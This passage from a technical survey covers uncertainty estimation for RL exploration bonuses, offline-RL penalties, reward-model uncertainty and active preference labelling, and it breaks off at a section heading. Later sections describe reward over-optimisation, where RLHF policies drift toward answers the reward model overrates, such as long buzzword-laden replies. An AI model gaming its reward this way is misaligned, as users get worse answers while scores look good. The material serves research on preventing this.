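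Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!*, an Atari game with very few rewards. The human reference score is 6,500, and none of the earlier methods in the comparison scored above zero. The bonus hurt performance where rewards were already frequent. On *Beam Rider*, the agent scored 68,700, against 188,200 for R2D2, the agent it was built on. Its median score over 57 games was 1,354% of the human level, compared with 1,921% for R2D2. *Agent57* (2020), which describes a successor, reports that Never Give Up can be unstable and may fail to learn some of its value functions even in simple environments.

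### Noise that stays novel

Random changes in what an agent observes can keep its exploration bonus high indefinitely. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. With features trained to predict actions, the agent explored each corridor to its end and then backtracked. With features from an untrained random network, or with RND alone, the agents learned only to avoid the walls, since hitting one ended the episode. They could keep the bonus high by moving back and forth between two squares.

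Exact visit counts can become useless if observations include even one irrelevant number that keeps changing. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied NovelD, a method that gives a bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode. It failed completely on tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games, because each observation included a step counter, so no observation ever repeated. Counting only the agent's position solved a task with several rooms but failed on one that required using a magical object. Counting the game's text messages solved the magical object task but failed on the one with several rooms.

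Action-predicting features avoid this manual choice, but they can omit things that matter. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to save keys for doors it will reach much later. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave one version of their agent hand-made features that included the number of keys, and kept its memory across three episodes. The agent tried a different combination of keys and doors in each, and its average score rose from 14,660 in the first episode to 34,040 in the third. With learned features, the agent did not vary its use of keys, presumably because the features barely encoded how many it held. This is close to feature collapse, and it means that some new situations earn no bonus.

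The method also assumes that an action has visible effects by the next observation. If a switch opens a door several steps later, learning to predict the action does not train the network to represent the door.

### E3B and the scale of the features

Henaff and colleagues proposed a bonus that replaces distances between states with a covariance matrix. Their method, E3B, uses features φ that also come from predicting actions, and computes

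bonus = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ

C = λ · I + sum of φᵢ φᵢᵀ over earlier states in the episode

The bonus depends only on visit counts when there are finitely many states and each has its own feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. C is then a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the visit counts plus λ, and the bonus for a state visited n times is 1/(n + λ). With λ = 0.1, the bonus is 10 for a new state, 0.91 after one visit and 0.10 after ten.

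E3B is also a kernel method. Its bonus multiplied by λ equals the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with noise variance λ, whose kernel is the dot product of two feature vectors. SNGP's variance has the same form, except that SNGP first passes the features through its random waves.

Without that step, the bonus cannot detect gaps in the data. Suppose an agent has visited states with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) a hundred times each, and now reaches (0.5, 0.5) for the first time. E3B's bonus is 0.005 for the new state and 0.010 for each old one, so the new state looks more familiar than either. A kernel count with a narrow RBF kernel would give the new state the largest bonus.

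Despite this weakness, E3B did better than the episodic bonus from Never Give Up in a direct comparison. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) combined the Never Give Up bonus with NovelD's lifetime bonus and tested the combination on 16 MiniHack tasks. It did better than using no bonus, which earned an average return of 0, but considerably worse than the versions that used E3B. They also report that another group found poor results for the same bonus on MiniGrid, a simpler set of grid worlds.

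Their possible explanation is the scale of the features. Never Give Up divides all distances by one number, so a feature with large values can dominate the others. E3B rescales each direction in feature space separately, much as the Mahalanobis distance does.

Suppose ten irrelevant features vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. An eleventh feature stays around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then shifts by 1 when the agent enters a new room. The squared distance between two states in the old room averages about 2,000, and even the nearest neighbours among 100 stored states are at squared distances in the hundreds. Entering the new room adds only about 1 to the squared distance. With E3B and λ = 0.1, the irrelevant features contribute about 0.1 to the bonus after 100 steps, and the new room adds about 0.9.

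The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before computing distances would have shown how much of the gap comes from scale. The comparison also came from E3B's own developers. The training budgets were very different too, with 35 billion frames for Never Give Up on Atari and 50 million steps for the MiniHack agents.

### Episode counts and lifetime counts

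The kernel may matter less than which experience the count covers. Henaff and colleagues compared a lifetime count with an episodic one in a task where an agent crosses several rooms with walls of lava. Both counts used only the agent's position as a feature. When the map never changed, the agent earned an average reward of 0.99 with the lifetime count and 0.83 with the episodic count. When each episode had a new map, it earned 0.00 with the lifetime count and 0.87 with the episodic count. Exploring the top-left corner of earlier maps, for example, had used up the lifetime bonus there, even if the goal was now in that corner.

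The episodic count has the opposite problem in a fixed maze of corridors with dead ends. Walking down any corridor earns the same bonus in every episode, so the agent has no reason to try a different one next time. The agent scored 0.10 with the episodic count and 0.96 with the lifetime count. Multiplying the two bonuses worked in both cases, scoring 0.83 on the changing maps and 0.91 in the corridors.

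Even a well-chosen bonus can be useless or harmful. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested E3B and NovelD with six network designs, five of which had some form of memory. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible path by trial and error and remember it. The table shows the success rates of three designs with no bonus and with E3B, averaged over ten runs.

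| Reward | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, E3B | LSTM, no bonus | LSTM, E3B | No memory, no bonus | No memory, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for success | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Also a small cost for leaving the path | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Also a payment for progress along the path | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

E3B was most useful when a small cost discouraged exploration, because no design learned anything then without a bonus. It lowered the success rate when the reward already guided the agent along the path (last row). Exploring further did not help agents without memory, because they could not retain what they found.

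Adding a bonus to the reward can change which policy is best, and the loss in the last row is consistent with this known risk. A bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, because such terms cancel along any trajectory. Neither the E3B bonus nor the NovelD bonus has this form, so either can change the best policy.

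### What kernel-based theory guarantees

Exploring by uncertainty has a theoretical guarantee when the kernel is fixed. Kayal and colleagues split learning into two phases. The agent first explores without reward, seeking the states and actions with the highest posterior variance. It then receives the reward function and plans with the data it collected.

The proof relies on a confidence interval in which, with high probability, the error of each prediction is at most a known multiple of the posterior standard deviation. Reducing that deviation everywhere therefore also limits the error everywhere. In the simplest version, the agent can place itself in any state, and it always picks the state and action with the highest variance. The variance doesn't depend on measured outcomes, so those outcomes don't influence which data the agent collects next. This keeps the samples unbiased and the interval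 narrow. An agent that must move from state to state needs more data, by a factor equal to the episode length.

The amount of data depends on the number of dimensions d and on how smooth the environment is. For Matérn kernels, a family whose parameter ν sets the smoothness, the number of samples needed to get within a given error of the best policy grows as

(1 / error)^(2 + d/ν)

A lower bound for one-step episodes has the same exponent, so no method can do much better in general. The cart-pole has four numbers for the state and one for the push, so d is 5. With ν = 2.5, the exponent is 4, and halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With 20 dimensions and the same ν, the exponent is 10, and it takes about 1,000 times as much.

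The guarantee's main assumption is that the kernel can represent the probability of each possible next state as a function of the current state and action, with a limit on how sharply that function varies. An abrupt change, such as the edge of a stairwell, can break this assumption. The theory also assumes a fixed kernel, but a kernel on latent features changes whenever the network learns. The guarantee therefore supports the principle behind Never Give Up and E3B but doesn't cover either method.

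### Novelty and uncertainty about value

A state can be familiar while its value is unknown. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede et al., 2025) illustrates this with a chain of states in which the training data contain only action a. Suppose the policy being evaluated takes action a in states 1 and 2 but action b in state 3. States 1 and 2, and action a in each, have high familiarity scores. But the data don't show what follows action b, so the policy's value is uncertain from state 1 onwards.

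A state can also be novel without its rewards being uncertain. For example, a corridor with new wallpaper is novel, but the agent may have good reason to expect the same rewards there as in any other corridor.

Zanger and colleagues' method, UVU, estimates uncertainty about value directly. It starts with a fixed network g with random weights and treats its output as if it were a table of Q-values. These Q-values imply a reward for each step:

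r_g = g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′)

A second network u then learns Q-values from these artificial rewards, using the same data and policy as the real task. If the data cover everything the policy does, u can recover g. Where they don't, u still differs from g, and the squared difference is used as the uncertainty.

Suppose γ = 0.7, and g is 1 in state 1, 0.5 in state 2 and 2 for action b in state 3. The data contain no example of action b, so u stays at its starting value there, say 0, and the gap is 2. In state 2, the artificial reward is 0.5 − 0.7 · 2 = −0.9. Since u is 0 for action b, its value for state 2 is also −0.9, and the gap is 1.4. The same calculation for state 1 gives a gap of 0.98. The uncertainty about action b carries over to the familiar states, multiplied by the discount factor at each step back.

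An exploration bonus spreads backwards in a similar way, because Q-learning adds up future bonuses. But a sum of future novelty is not the same as the uncertainty of a value. Zanger and colleagues note that passing single-step uncertainties back through the Bellman equation produces upper bounds whose tightness remains an open problem.

They also proved that in infinitely wide networks, half of UVU's squared gap equals, on average, the variance of an ensemble of Q-networks. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. At infinite width, this kernel stays fixed during training, so the network behaves like a kernel method.

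Matching an ensemble's variance is useful only if that variance measures uncertainty correctly. In *An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning*, which shares three authors with the UVU paper, Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues (2026) found that the variance of wide networks trained by gradient descent differs from the posterior variance. Known corrections remove this difference in ordinary prediction tasks. Wu and colleagues showed that no such correction is possible for the usual form of Q-learning, in which each training step treats the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as a fixed target. They instead derived an upper confidence bound on the value and trained a network to estimate it. An agent can explore by choosing the action with the highest bound.

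### Penalties when the dataset is fixed

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more data. Suppose the data show that turning left is worth 5 but contain no right turns, and the Q-network mistakenly values a right turn at 9. An agent that could act would try turning right and correct the mistake, but an offline agent keeps the wrong value, and Bellman updates spread the error to earlier states.

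A penalty for unfamiliar actions addresses this, but a penalty of λ times (1 − familiarity score) can never exceed λ. With λ = 3, the right turn is worth at least 6, so the agent still prefers it. A penalty of λ times the distance from the data has no upper limit. With the same λ and a distance of 2, the right turn is worth 3 and the agent turns left.

Faults in a novelty score also have different effects when the score is used as a penalty instead of a bonus. Irrelevant noise attracts an exploring agent but makes an offline agent avoid familiar states. If features collapse, an exploring agent misses something new, while an offline agent may take a dangerous action without any penalty. Because the offline policy is trained to maximise reward minus penalty, training favours actions whose reward is overestimated and whose penalty is too low.

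In Kayal and colleagues' planning phase, the agent plans from a fixed dataset but adds the uncertainty to its training reward instead of subtracting it. It can do this because the exploration phase was designed to leave little uncertainty. Most offline datasets come from people or agents who were trying to do a task, so they usually cover fewer possibilities.

### Distances that follow the data

In *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) penalise each state-action pair by its average distance to the five nearest examples in the dataset. Their agent trains in a learned model of the environment. An encoder turns a state and an action into latent features, and a decoder predicts the next state from them.

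Straight-line distance between these features can mislead, because the encoder may place very different situations close together. Tennenholtz and Mannor measure distance by how much the decoder's prediction changes along a path between two points, and take the shortest such path:

distance(z₁, z₂) = smallest possible total change in the decoder's output on any path from z₁ to z₂

Suppose the latent space has one dimension and the decoder predicts a position of 0 at z = 0, 0.1 at z = 1 and 10 at z = 2, rising steadily in between. Both z = 0 and z = 2 are a straight-line distance of 1 from z = 1, but the path distance is 0.1 to z = 0 and 9.9 to z = 2. The full method also counts changes in the decoder's predicted noise and averages over several decoders trained on different samples of the data.

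In a small four-room environment, the path distance was largest for the room that takes longest to reach, as walking distance would be. Straight-line distance in the latent space did not separate the rooms this way.

The table gives average returns on simulated robots, where higher is better. The ensemble column shows MOPO, a method that uses the same kind of learned model but computes its penalty from an ensemble. The medium datasets come from a partly trained agent, and the mixed ones add data from an expert.

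| Robot and dataset | Average in the data | Path distance | Straight-line distance | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 299 | 685 | 544 | 677 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,021 | 1,676 | 1,320 | 1,202 |
| Hopper, mixed | 1,849 | 574 | 815 | 1,063 |
| Walker2d, random | 1 | 412 | 388 | 396 |
| Walker2d, medium | 498 | 1,269 | 312 | 518 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 1,062 | 1,515 | 1,255 | 1,296 |
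| HalfCheetah, random | −303 | 2,560 | 512 | 4,114 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 3,945 | 5,168 | 4,096 | 4,974 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 8,059 | 7,989 | 7,304 | 7,594 |

The path distance beat the ensemble on seven of the nine datasets, most clearly on the medium ones. Straight-line distance, which an ordinary RBF kernel uses, beat the ensemble on only one. These results give little reason to prefer straight-line distance to an ensemble, although the paper describes it as performing well on many of the benchmarks.

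The path-distance method also uses an ensemble of decoders, so distance alone doesn't explain its lead. Tennenholtz and Mannor took MOPO's scores from its original paper instead of rerunning it. On the mixed Hopper data, every penalty in the table scored below the data's average, while imitating the data scored 3,907.

The reported gains were larger on simulated driving, where each dataset held only five episodes and straight-line distance did clearly worse than path distance. Finding the shortest paths made the method about five times slower than using the decoder's own variance.

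### How ensembles compare

Ensemble size makes a large difference when the data are incomplete. Zanger and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent has to reach a door of a given colour. The dataset came from an agent that was expert at most doors but always failed at some, such as those in the north wall. Before each attempt, the new agent could reject the doors whose value it was least certain about. The table gives the average return for the smallest and largest grids.

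| Method | Grid size 5 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting doors at random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with an added prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Plain RND did worse than rejecting doors at random. Most combinations of door and grid were in the dataset, so the failures did not come from novel inputs. They occurred because the agent had not learned what would happen if it behaved differently from the agent that collected the data. A familiarity score on the starting state would probably fail for the same reason.

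A single UVU model matched the ensemble of 35, while on the largest grid an ensemble of 3 earned almost a third less return than the ensemble of 35. The test measured how well each method recognised tasks it could not do, so it doesn't show how well the same estimates would work as a penalty during training.

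## Estimating how far a reward model can be trusted

A reward model also learns from a fixed dataset of people's choices between answers. It can score any text, but its training connects scores to human judgement only for the answers that people compared.

Training adjusts the model so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability P that people choose the preferred answer:

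loss = −log P = log(1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected)))

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. Answers that nobody compared don't appear in the loss, so their scores depend on how the network extrapolates.

This becomes a problem when a policy trained against the reward model starts writing new kinds of answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A short, useful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and repeated buzzwords scores 20, with no indication that the higher score is unreliable.

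Latent features can sometimes reveal such answers. *CoRe* (2026) compared real and generated videos by the features that a reward model computes from them. The two groups were almost perfectly separate, with only 1.3% of a video's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. The generated videos lay beyond the high-scoring end of the real ones, where the reward model had no training examples, and they all received high scores. In language models, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that answers exploiting the reward model's flaws were outliers by Mahalanobis distance in its latent space, which was trained to keep mainly the information relevant to preferences.

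*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that when policies were held more tightly to their starting model, their answers moved closer to the centroid of the reward model's training data, but disagreement about those answers within an ensemble of reward models, a measure of uncertainty, increased. Distance to a single centroid is a crude measure, since the centroid of several clusters can lie in a gap between them. Still, the result shows that a short distance by one measure doesn't guarantee a reliable score.

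### The uncertainty of a linear head

In many reward models, the last layer is a linear head that computes the score as r = θᵀz, where z is the vector of latent features for a prompt and answer together and θ is a vector of weights. A Bayesian linear head has a probability distribution over θ instead of a single best value. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ.

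After training, the Laplace approximation treats the distribution over the weights as normal, centred on the best-fitting weights. Its covariance is H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which includes a term for the prior. H is large in directions where moving the weights quickly worsens the fit, and the data determine the weights well in those directions.

For a comparison whose answers have features z⁺ and z⁻, let d = z⁺ − z⁻. The loss is log(1 + exp(−θᵀd)), and differentiating it twice gives P(1 − P) · d dᵀ. Adding up all comparisons and the prior gives

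H = λ · I + sum over comparisons of P(1 − P) · d dᵀ

The score is a weighted sum of the entries of θ, so its variance is zᵀH⁻¹z and its standard deviation is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Suppose the first feature is an answer's length, from 0 for short to 1 for long, and the second is 1 if the answer contains computer code. The training data consist of 99 comparisons between a long answer (1, 0) and a short one (0, 0), so d is always (1, 0) or (−1, 0). If we set λ = 1 and leave out the factor P(1 − P) for simplicity, H is diag(100, 1). A long answer without code has u = √(1/100) = 0.1. The uncertainty for (0, 1), a short answer with code, is still 1, its starting value, because no comparison involved code.

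### The same formula as a kernel method

The variance u² is also the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with the linear kernel k(z, z′) = zᵀz′/λ. A standard matrix identity turns zᵀH⁻¹z into the earlier variance formula for Gaussian processes, with the feature differences d in place of the measured inputs. Each comparison has a noise variance of 1 / (P(1 − P)), or 1 if the factor P(1 − P) is left out. In the example, the starting variance of a long answer is 1. Averaging 99 measurements with noise variance 1 gives a noise variance of 1/99, so the data remove 1 / (1 + 1/99) = 0.99 of the starting variance. That leaves a variance of 0.01, so u = 0.1, as before. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise starts from a linear reward on a language model's features and arrives at a Gaussian-process variance.

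An RBF kernel gives very different results on the same 99 comparisons. The table shows the standard deviation of the difference in score between each answer and the short answer (0, 0). For the linear head, this equals u, because the score of (0, 0) is always 0. The RBF kernel has a scale of 0.1 and a starting variance of 1.

| Answer | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Long (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
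| Medium length (0.5, 0) | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| Three times as long (3, 0) | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| Short, with code (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.23 |

No training answer had medium length, yet the linear head gives a medium-length answer half the uncertainty of a long one. The linear head's uncertainty depends only on the direction and magnitude of z, so it can't detect gaps between clusters of training data. E3B's exploration bonus has the same weakness.

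The low uncertainty is justified if the true reward is linear in the features, because the scores at the two ends then determine the score in the middle. But if people like medium-length answers best, a linear head can't represent that preference, and u stays low anyway. The third row resembles the generated videos in *CoRe*, which lay beyond the range of the real ones. At three times the length of any training answer, u is still less than a third of its value for an answer with code.

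An RBF kernel would flag both cases, but it requires a suitable kernel scale and more computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) compared a Gaussian process with a neural network that had a Bayesian linear head on the task of minimizing a function using pairwise comparisons. The Gaussian process used a Matérn kernel, which, like the RBF kernel, depends on distance. With ten input variables, it ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the linear head used its full budget of 4,000.

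### One score or the difference between two

Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the preferences those scores imply. One reward model may score two answers 7 and 5 while another scores them 107 and 105. Both pairs of scores imply the same preference, but an ensemble of the two models would give each answer a very high uncertainty because its two scores differ by 100. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, conclude that the uncertainty of a single score is ill-defined when the training data contain only preferences.

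In the linear head, features that depend only on the prompt are the same for both answers, so they cancel in d, and comparisons never reduce the uncertainty about their weights. Suppose the second feature in the example marked medical questions instead of code. A long and a short answer to a medical question would be (1, 1) and (0, 1), each with u of about 1. Their difference, (1, 0), has an uncertainty of only 0.1. To judge which answer is better, one should therefore apply the formula to the difference between the feature vectors.

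Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by training a model that reads the prompt and both answers together and predicts the difference in reward. They gave it an SNGP head, which approximates an RBF kernel with random cosine waves, and trained it on 6,766 comparisons. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, accuracy was 87.3% with the head and 87.7% without it. Average uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and on a harder test, RM-Bench, than on the training data, and the model was wrong more often on pairs where it was more uncertain.

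They then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it judges. The table compares this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Sending all pairs instead of none raised accuracy from 87.3% to 92.3% on RewardBench and from 68.0% to 88.1% on RM-Bench.

| Test | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
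|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Sending 43% of the RewardBench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 86% of the possible gain when the pairs were chosen for their uncertainty and 36% when they were chosen at random. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs, but sending them still gave higher accuracy for the same running time. At about 540 seconds, accuracy was 90.6% with uncertain pairs and 89.1% with random ones. However, random selection is a weak baseline. A stronger one would be to send the pairs with the smallest predicted difference in reward, which requires no uncertainty estimate.

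*UBP2* (2026) models the reward in control tasks with a Gaussian process and includes the RBF kernel in its theoretical analysis. The analysis assumes that the model's error bounds are correct, which would be hard to check for a kernel on the features of a large language model.

### How RewardUQ compared the methods

The broadest comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models is *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, February 2026). It tested four methods, none of which uses an RBF kernel.

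| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Disagreement among 20 small networks that share the same features | Fixed |
| Ensemble of adapters | Disagreement among 8 copies, each with its own small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) | Adapted |
| Dropout | Disagreement among 20 runs with random features switched off | Trained further |
| Bayesian linear head | The formula for u | Fixed |

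The dropout method scores an answer by how much more probable the answer is under the trained language model than under the original one, and has no separate reward output.

Yang and colleagues started from two families of language models. The general-purpose Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork reward models, with up to 8 billion, are Qwen3 models that others had trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods need more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained each method on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). They tested on RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

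Each method gives an answer an interval of r ± β · u. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (T + 0.2 · F) − CF / (F + 0.2 · T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident correct and confident wrong predictions. The table applies the formula to four imaginary models, each tested on 100 pairs.

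| Correct predictions | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 5 | 0.34 |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 70 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.62 |

A high ranking score does not prove that a model's uncertainty estimate is good. The second model assigns high confidence to every prediction, so its uncertainty estimate is useless, but it still scores higher than the first, which assigns high confidence to half of its correct predictions and a quarter of its wrong ones. The last model also assigns high confidence to every prediction and scores well only because it is accurate.

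The Bayesian linear head scored best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The researchers had tuned every method on UltraFeedback, so part of the linear head's lead elsewhere may come from being less sensitive to its hyperparameters.

The linear head and the ensemble of heads, which rely on fixed features, did much better when they started from Skywork models than from general-purpose ones. With general-purpose models, they did worse than the adapter and dropout methods, which can change the features. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) describes a similar limit in chemistry, where a Gaussian process on fixed language-model features can struggle unless the features already capture relevant patterns.

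The Skywork models helped partly because they were more accurate, but they also made more confident correct predictions. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models, and Yang and colleagues conclude that many of those studies could have got better results by starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. The ranking score improved less and less as model size increased, which they attribute to overconfidence in larger models.

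They also measured calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model assigns 80% probability to each preference in a set and 70% of them are correct, the error for that set is 0.1. For two Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, the average error was below 0.1 for every method. A second measure, the error of the upper and lower bounds on each probability, was below 0.01. But it penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so an interval from 0% to 100% would have zero error. Across all settings, this second error was usually below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the largest Qwen3 model.

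For the linear head in these tests, Yang and colleagues left the factor P(1 − P) out of the full formula to avoid recomputing H whenever the weights change. The factor is never more than 0.25, so omitting it makes u at most about half its full value wherever the data cover a direction well. They also set β to 0.5, which halved the interval again, while for the ensemble of heads and for dropout they set it to 2. The linear head may therefore rank answers well by uncertainty, but one can't read its interval as the range in which the true reward probably lies.

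*RewardUQ* did not test policy training, because Yang and colleagues wanted to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the effects of reinforcement learning. But training pushes a policy toward answers with high scores, including those that are high by mistake, and a fixed set of test pairs doesn't reproduce this effect. Subtracting a multiple of u from the reward would help only if u is high on the answers the policy finds.

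Other methods give intervals without a kernel. Pan and colleagues train a reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward, then use held-out data to set the interval's width. This requires numerical ratings, not only preferences, and the interval's guarantee applies to answers like those in the held-out data. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a Bayesian last layer needs only one pass through the network and one matrix multiplication. They warn that preference labels can harm calibration, because a choice that 51% of people would make gets the same label as one that 99% would make.

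### Choosing comparisons for people to label

Uncertainty can also show which comparisons are worth paying people to make. One common criterion is information gain, the amount that a person's answer is expected to reveal about the reward model's weights. For an ensemble, it is

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose two reward models both give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each model's prediction, so the gain is 0. Both models predict a toss-up, so one more label would do little to improve them. If one model predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, because the label would show which model is closer to the truth.

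This criterion works less well when people label many pairs at once. If one pair has a high gain, near-copies of it do too, so a batch can consist largely of the same question. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by adding a term that favours prompts in sparsely labelled parts of latent space:

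selection score = gain + β · [ log D − ψ(n + 1) / m ]

D is twice the distance from the prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour among all prompts, labelled or not, for a fixed k. The count n is the number of labelled prompts within D/2 of the prompt, m is the number of features, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first labelled neighbour lowers the bracket by 1/m and the second by half as much. This count works like a kernel count with a sharp edge, since each labelled prompt counts as 1 inside the radius and 0 outside it. Choosing prompts this way raises the estimated entropy of the labelled set, meaning that the set spreads more evenly over latent space.

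Melo and colleagues tested the method on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. It needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict preferences equally well, while information gain alone was no better than random choice. The reduction was 31–33% with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. When they tested the resulting reward models on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data, the reduction was 68%, and information gain alone also beat random choice.

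The Reddit data contained about 14,000 prompts in nearly 93,000 comparisons, so each prompt appeared six or seven times on average. Only about 70% of the prompts in batches chosen by information gain were distinct, while batches chosen by the new method contained almost no repeats for most of training. A simple rule against repeating a prompt within a batch might therefore achieve part of the saving. The added term measures only how unusual the prompt is, so it does not favour unusual answers to common prompts. Melo and colleagues warn that it may favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered across latent space, much as random noise attracts an exploring agent.

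Estimating information gain requires many plausible reward models, and training them separately takes a lot of computation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead represents a network's weights as θ = A · s + θ₀, where s is a short vector and A and θ₀ are fixed. The method keeps a normal distribution over s and updates it after each label. If s has 100 numbers, the covariance matrix has 10,000 entries, compared with 10¹² for a distribution over a million weights. On simulated control tasks, the method needed no more labels than four alternatives and ran much faster.

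The pair of answers whose ranking is most uncertain is not always the most useful one for training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing two answers from a pool written by 30 language models. Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 3 ± 0.2, B has 1 ± 0.2 and C has 2.2 ± 1.5. A rule that maximizes uncertainty picks A and C, because it is least clear which of them is better. DeltaUCB, one of the paper's new rules, picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in reward. Here that pair is B and C, since C might be better by as much as 2.9.

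DeltaUCB and a second rule that favours large differences gave better results overall than the purely uncertainty-seeking rule. The new rules matched or beat earlier ways of building preference datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. A large language model supplied the labels, so it is uncertain how much data the rules would save with human labels, which are noisier. Melo and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 60–75% between people who compare answers.

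## Training a policy against an uncertain reward model

Reward over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the true quality of the answers falls. Asking people to judge every answer during training costs too much, so researchers usually study the problem with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller "proxy" model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. Typically both scores rise at first, then the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

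### How the policy creates the shift

The reward model's training data stay the same while the policy is trained, but the policy drifts towards answers that score highly, including some that the reward model overrates. Suppose a policy can write 100 equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer is then overrated by about 2.5 on average. If ten of the 100 answers are unlike the training data and their errors have a standard deviation of 3, one of those ten gets the top score about 90% of the time. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the answers that the reward model scores least accurately.

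Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this shift in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They called an answer supported if a model of the reward model's training answers allowed all of its tokens (words or pieces of words). The share of unsupported answers grew during policy training. In comparisons of the policy's answers with the starting model's, the proxy agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time for supported answers and 58.1% for unsupported ones (guessing would give 50%).

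The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β · KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. An answer that has become 100 times as likely contributes 4.6β to the penalty, whether the reward model was trained on thousands of similar answers or none. Dai and colleagues object that this makes the right penalty strength hard to choose and keeps the policy from exploring regions where the reward model is reliable.

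### Subtracting, worst cases and filtering

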